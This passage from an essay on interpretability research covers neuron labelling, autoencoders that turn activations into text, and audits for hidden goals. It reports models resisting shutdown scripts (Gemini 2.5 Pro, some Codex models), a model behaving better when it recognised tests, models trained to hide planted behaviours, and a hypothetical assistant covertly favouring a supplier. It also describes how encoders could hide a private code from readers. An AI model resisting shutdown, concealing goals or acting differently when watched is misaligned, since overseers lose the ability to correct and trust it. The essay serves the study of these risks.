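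Better tools helped in some cases. One neuron responded to text about the *Titanic* and to other passages that seemed unrelated. Researchers then noticed that the next word in those passages was often "boat", which the automatic tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding words. But someone determined to find a connection can find one in almost any collection of texts. During training, another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as a single job that grew. Watching it grow is better evidence for that view than explaining the combination afterwards, but a stricter judge could still count two jobs. Cammarata concedes that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job, and doesn't think it matters much.

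Predicting a neuron's behaviour is a harder test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and describe each one in words. Given only the description, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage. The alternatives were random texts, which seldom relate to the neuron's subject, and this made the task easier. In a more demanding test, they replaced a neuron's activations with ones a model had guessed from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage that removing the neuron did to Qwen's predictions. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

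They also found that the model depends mostly on strong activations. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token to a few of its many small sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of activations in the chosen sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise each time. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38 to 21.5 per cent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. So even if every neuron had a clear label, a complete account of how a large model chose one token could involve hundreds of thousands of labels. inneratom-ai also suggests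 that neurons in some mixture-of-experts models look selective partly because the model has already sorted similar tokens together, but hasn't checked this for the model that Tigges and colleagues used. Nor has inneratom-ai yet tested the claim that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job.

According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the leading models' workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone could know what most neurons respond to without understanding how they work together to produce an answer. Labelling neurons also doesn't establish which of them are responsible for an answer, since two separate groups can each be enough to change it.

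Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors expects overlapping storage in the residual stream, where space is short, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, researchers can study neurons directly but still need something like a sparse autoencoder to read what passes between layers. It is also unclear whether any of these results apply to companies' unpublished designs, as testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

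### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replace the list of features with ordinary prose. An autoencoder has two parts. Here the encoder turns a set of activations into text, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. If h is the original set of activations, e the encoder and d the decoder, a natural measure of the error is

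‖h − d(e(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. A low error shows that the text carries a lot of information about the activations. It doesn't show that the text means what it seems to mean, for the same reason that the truth values of sentences don't fix what words refer to.

Let σ be any reshuffling of the possible texts, such as one that swaps "cat" and "dog" wherever they occur. Replace the encoder with one that applies σ to its text before passing it on, and the decoder with one that first undoes σ. The reconstruction is then

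d(σ⁻¹(σ(e(h)))) = d(e(h)),

exactly as before. The new encoder writes "dog" whenever the old one wrote "cat", and the score doesn't change.

A swap this complete is unlikely if both parts start as language models that already use English normally. But training could still teach them a partial code, in which punctuation or word choice carries information that no human reader would notice. A description of 100 tokens, each chosen from 50,000, can carry about 1,560 bits, which leaves plenty of room for such a code.

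A description can also be in plain English and explain nothing. If the encoder worked out the original prompt and quoted it, a decoder with a copy of the model could run the prompt and recover the activations exactly. The description might also include a false claim, such as that the model intends to deceive a patient about a medicine. If the word "medicine" is enough for the decoder to reconstruct the activations, the false claim about deception doesn't make the reconstruction any worse.

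Researchers can test for each of these problems. If the text is a private code, a separately trained decoder should fail to reconstruct the activations from it. If deleting a claim leaves the reconstruction just as good, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. The most informative test is to change the text, rebuild the activations from the new version and put them into the model. If changing "Paris" to "Rome" makes the model answer as though the city were Rome, the word is connected to the model's behaviour as a reader would expect. This test goes beyond reconstruction because it uses the ordinary meaning of the words to predict what the model will do.

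### What better tools can and cannot remove

Computing power has done most to reduce the labour of interpreting models. AI agents can now describe neurons and test the descriptions, which people once did by hand. More data and repeated runs reduce statistical noise, and comparing results with those from random networks exposes many false discoveries. New training methods have reduced the worst errors of at least one sparse autoencoder, though in a model far smaller than commercial ones.

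More data doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which an input X is either 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. If we switch off either component, the network still gives the right output for both inputs, so A alone and B alone each look like a complete explanation. There are no other inputs to try, and preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help because the two are equally simple.

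A different intervention solves the problem. If we set A to 1 when X is 0, the output changes to 1, which rules out the explanation that uses only B because it predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation that uses only A, so only the explanation that includes both components remains. In a large network, this kind of ambiguity is partly a practical obstacle, because the right experiment may exist but researchers don't know where to look for it, since two pathways may back each other up only in some contexts.

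Computing power cannot settle whether "diy" and "do it yourself" count as one job, because that depends on how finely researchers want to divide a neuron's behaviour. A natural language autoencoder with no reconstruction error could still use words in a private sense. If GPT-2 treats "someone" and "somebody" differently, an accurate tool will show that difference, and researchers could remove it only by changing the model.

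## What the answers mean for research

More computing power helps with only some of the obstacles to interpretability, so researchers who can't answer a question about a network should first find out why.

| Why there is no answer yet | What to do |
|---|---|
| No fact makes one answer correct | Ask a different question that does have an answer |
| The answer depends on facts outside the network | Collect training data and records of how people use the model |
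| The evidence singles out an answer only under an assumption | State the assumption and test it |
| Finding the answer could take far too long in the worst case | Look for easier cases, or build models that are easier to read |
| The tools aren't accurate or fast enough | Improve the tools |

### Looking for a hidden goal

One practical question can raise all of these problems. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to choose suppliers, and the assistant recommends a firm called Norvik more often than the managers expected. The managers want to know whether the assistant has a hidden goal of winning business for Norvik.

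Researchers might find a number inside the model that is higher for Norvik than for other firms and makes a recommendation more likely. They could describe it as a desire for Norvik to do well or as a habit of choosing Norvik. If no fact favours either description, the managers should ask something that has an answer, such as whether the assistant recommends Norvik when a rival is cheaper and better on every listed measure. But they shouldn't give up on the original question too soon, because an assistant that wanted Norvik to do well might find new ways to help it, such as losing a rival's paperwork, and a habit of choosing Norvik wouldn't lead to that.

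Some of the evidence is outside the network. Two firms may be called Norvik, and only the company's records show which one the assistant is dealing with. The training data might contain articles praising Norvik, or show that human judges rewarded answers that named it. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this kind of investigation by training a hidden goal into a model and asking teams of researchers to find it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that several teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) points out that the teams' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Developers should run such a search on their own data, but a goal that a model picked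 up from rewards might leave nothing so obvious to find.

If the assistant treats Norvik fairly in every test, the managers must assume that it can't tell tests from real use to conclude that it will also be fair in real use. Anthropic found that this assumption failed for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in tests because it had become good at recognising them. A team led by Jack Lindsey took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

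That figure also assumes that the subtraction did nothing except remove the model's awareness of being in a test. Nanda and colleagues think this is roughly right, but they note that the direction might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the subtraction could have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. Researchers could check the assumption by making the same change in a model that behaves well whether or not anyone is testing it.

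The managers might also want proof that no request of any kind would trigger the goal. For a general-purpose assistant, this could take longer than anyone can wait, but they could make it easier by restricting what the assistant accepts. For example, if it accepts only a form with ten yes-or-no fields, there are 1,024 ways to fill in the form, and they can test every one.

They could also choose a model that is easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than equally accurate circuits in an ordinary model that predicted text just as well. In a comment on the announcement, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuits for a model's high-level goals, which presumably have many more parts. In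 *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, jacob_drori repeated the main experiments and found evidence that the circuits don't match what the models compute. If so, a developer could fully understand such a circuit and still be wrong about how the model works.

### Tests on planted goals

Even when the evidence would settle the question, current tools might miss the goal. To measure how often this happens, researchers use *model organisms*, which are models they train to have a known flaw. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them by training hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, into Llama 3.3 70B. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

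At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs with conversation alone. The most successful tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text. It raised the success rate to 58 per cent without using the model's internals. Steering the model towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3 per cent, and sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model.

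Tools that used internal access did better on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could supply the right evidence without helping, because the agent ignored it or couldn't separate it from noise.

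When a model explains its own decisions, tools that examine its internals can look unnecessary, so *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) controlled what its models said. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite a false rule based on other facts. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the rest.

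When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were missing or false, methods that measure how strongly each fact influences the answer raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help, apparently because their results mostly reflected which facts were in the input rather than which ones affected the decision.

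Zhong and colleagues also proved that a tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the tool adds about a new decision beyond what the agent already knows from the examples, the model's explanation and the new input. A gain of five percentage points needs at least 0.005 nats. If the model's explanation of its rule is already true and complete, I is close to zero, and no tool can help much. An auditor who could ask more questions might also find the important facts by changing one fact at a time. The internal methods in this experiment usefully reduced the number of questions needed, but they didn't reveal anything that unlimited testing could not.

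The results of such tests also depend on how researchers plant the flaw. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that how interpretable a model organism is depends strongly on how it was trained. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), audits without internal access succeeded more often on models that expressed their planted bias more often (correlation 0.79). A tool that finds planted goals may therefore fail on goals that arise by accident. Researchers could partly test for this by planting the same goal in several ways and checking whether the tool finds it each time.

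### The research programmes on offer

Amodei called for an "MRI for AI", a checkup with a high chance of detecting problems such as lying or seeking power, and bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. The company had already found more than 30 million features in one of its models, and Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Much of the remaining work would be to find the remaining features and automate circuit tracing.

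This plan assumes that the obstacles are mostly practical. The uniqueness results don't refute it, because a test can detect most problems without providing the only correct explanation of a model. Doctors can read a brain scan because they have compared many earlier scans with known illnesses, but researchers testing for hidden goals can compare their results with known goals mainly in models where they planted the goals themselves.

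Amodei described a race between interpretability and models' growing abilities. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* urged developers to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, lists how well people can see inside a model as one of the things that determine whether they lose control of it. Slowing down makes sense if the obstacles are practical, since better tools take time to build, but it wouldn't help with a question that has no answer.

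In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that the mechanistic approach is a mistake. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could reduce its behaviour to a paragraph. They add that a short account would leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They also argue that years of work have produced almost nothing of lasting value. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla used for one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

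Hendrycks and Hiscott are probably right that a model can't be explained in a paragraph, but most researchers don't need an explanation that short. A much longer one could still help them find evidence of a particular goal. The point about unusual cases is a stronger objection to any promise that a model has *no* hidden goal.

They would start instead from patterns of activity across the whole network, as meteorologists study the weather without following every molecule. One such approach is to steer models along directions for properties such as honesty. Researchers can do this without fully explaining the network, but they still have to know what a direction represents. The evidence so far is mixed. Steering towards honesty made audits less successful in AuditBench, but Anthropic got a useful warning about Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting a single direction.

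Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and announced in December 2025 that it had turned to *pragmatic interpretability*. Its researchers choose a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. They then look for a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards that goal. They try the simplest methods first, including ones that don't look inside the model.

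Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had become disappointed with the results of more ambitious work. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. For the first half of the year, it judged them mainly by how well they rebuilt activations, but it learned more about their usefulness by trying them on real tasks. Nanda (2025) explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods were better at detecting or changing a known concept. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, partly because very powerful AI may arrive soon.

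In one investigation, the team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that shutdown did, the model always complied, so they stopped without examining its activations. The new prompt was a good test because a model trying to preserve itself should have kept resisting. The explanation may not apply to other models, because Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

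The pragmatic approach assumes that the obstacles to full understanding are practical but too large to overcome in time, and that partial understanding is often enough. It also relies on proxy tasks being good guides to future models, and Nanda and colleagues warn that they may not be. For example, a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss strategic deception.

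*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that judging research this way will stop it from producing understanding. Methods that use a model's internals take more work than prompting, yet they have to beat prompting on the chosen measure to stay in use. Research that reveals how a model works without improving results on that measure will then lose support. In a comment on the DeepMind post, Richard Ngo objected more broadly that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before inventing them.

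Nanda and colleagues answer that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers might have to find a hidden goal, for instance, or predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. They also want some of the field to continue curiosity-driven research. Proxy tasks are a good answer if they are hard to do without understanding, and the Pando results show why this condition matters. A team that tested its tools only on models that explain themselves truthfully would conclude that internal access was worthless and drop the methods that help when a model's explanation is false.

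Leo Gao, who led the work on models with mostly zero weights, still aims for full understanding. *An ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025) compares such understanding to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from what it prints. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail in a new kind of model. One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable because answering even one question with certainty requires showing that nothing else in the model overturns the answer.

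Researchers can use the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) to gauge how distant Gao's aim is. It is a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The center argues that researchers will probably need to understand models with a few hundred parameters easily before they can fully understand models with billions. If they kept failing on models this small, they could no longer blame the size of language models.

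### When there has to be a single explanation

Researchers in all these programmes must decide what to do when several explanations pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues think researchers could make the tests stricter by requiring an explanation to meet many different criteria instead of scoring perfectly on one. Or they could stop expecting only one explanation to pass, and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. Physicists already accept two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrange's and Hamilton's, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

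Researchers who want to control a model can often accept more than one explanation. If two explanations predict the same effect for every intervention, a developer who wants the assistant to stop favouring Norvik can use either. But researchers usually know only that the predictions match for the interventions they have tried.

Méloux and colleagues discuss a dispute that shows why this matters. Makelov and colleagues argued that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the model. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that the explanation was still useful for prediction and control. Both could be right, because researchers may be able to steer a behaviour through a pathway that doesn't normally produce it. But a developer who tried to stop the behaviour by removing that pathway would fail, as happened with the two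 dimensions that seemed to hold the carried 1 in Llama's addition.

A safety guarantee is more demanding. Suppose every test so far fits two explanations: the assistant wants Norvik to win contracts, or it wants the approval of a manager who happens to like Norvik. The company can predict tomorrow's recommendation without knowing which is true, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about what the assistant will do when that manager leaves. To guarantee that the assistant will then choose fairly, the company has to show that it would do so under every explanation that hasn't been ruled out. Those explanations can still differ in ways that don't affect the danger.

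Redundant circuits raise a similar problem. If either of two circuits can produce a dangerous behaviour, an accurate account of one may explain a past incident, but disabling that circuit may not prevent another incident.

To say what the assistant wants, researchers have to find out whether its goal is Norvik's success or the manager's approval. They need an experiment that separates the two, such as telling the assistant that the manager now prefers another firm. If no possible experiment could separate two descriptions of a goal, either would be good enough for deciding how to use the assistant, though someone who simply wanted to understand it might still be dissatisfied.

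### Whether good predictions make reference irrelevant

Two explanations of a model can give the same predictions on every test researchers have tried but different predictions on new ones. This is one problem with the view that it makes no difference what a model's internal states refer to if researchers can predict what the model will do.

For example, one edit made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2025, Nanda compared a model's knowledge to a database. The edit might have replaced the record that put the tower in Paris, or it might have left that record in place and added many new ones that outweighed it. Either would explain why the model gave directions to Rome. But if a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer Rome. That answer makes sense if the edit added many records about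 Rome, but is hard to explain if it replaced only one.

The same distinction matters when developers try to remove dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons, from a model before they publish its weights. If the knowledge is only suppressed, anyone with the weights can restore it much more easily than they could teach the model the subject again. Testing the model only by asking it questions might not reveal whether the knowledge was removed or suppressed.

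Two claims about reference can likewise make the same predictions in some situations and different ones in others. A state inside the purchasing assistant might track the firm Norvik or just the name "Norvik", and the predictions differ only once the firm changes its name. Researchers could tell the assistant that the firm had a new name and that an unrelated business had taken the old one, then see which business it favoured.

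New tests can't distinguish between some claims about reference. We can predict what the identical networks on Earth and Twin Earth will write without knowing whether "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ. But people who run an AI agent also have to predict the effects of its outputs, and for the two agents that planned to delete "the customer database", those effects depended on what the name referred to.

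The sceptic is right about distinctions that affect neither a model's outputs nor their consequences. Whether "Norvik" refers to the firm or to a brief stage of it is probably one of these, and the managers don't need to settle it to decide whether to keep using the assistant.
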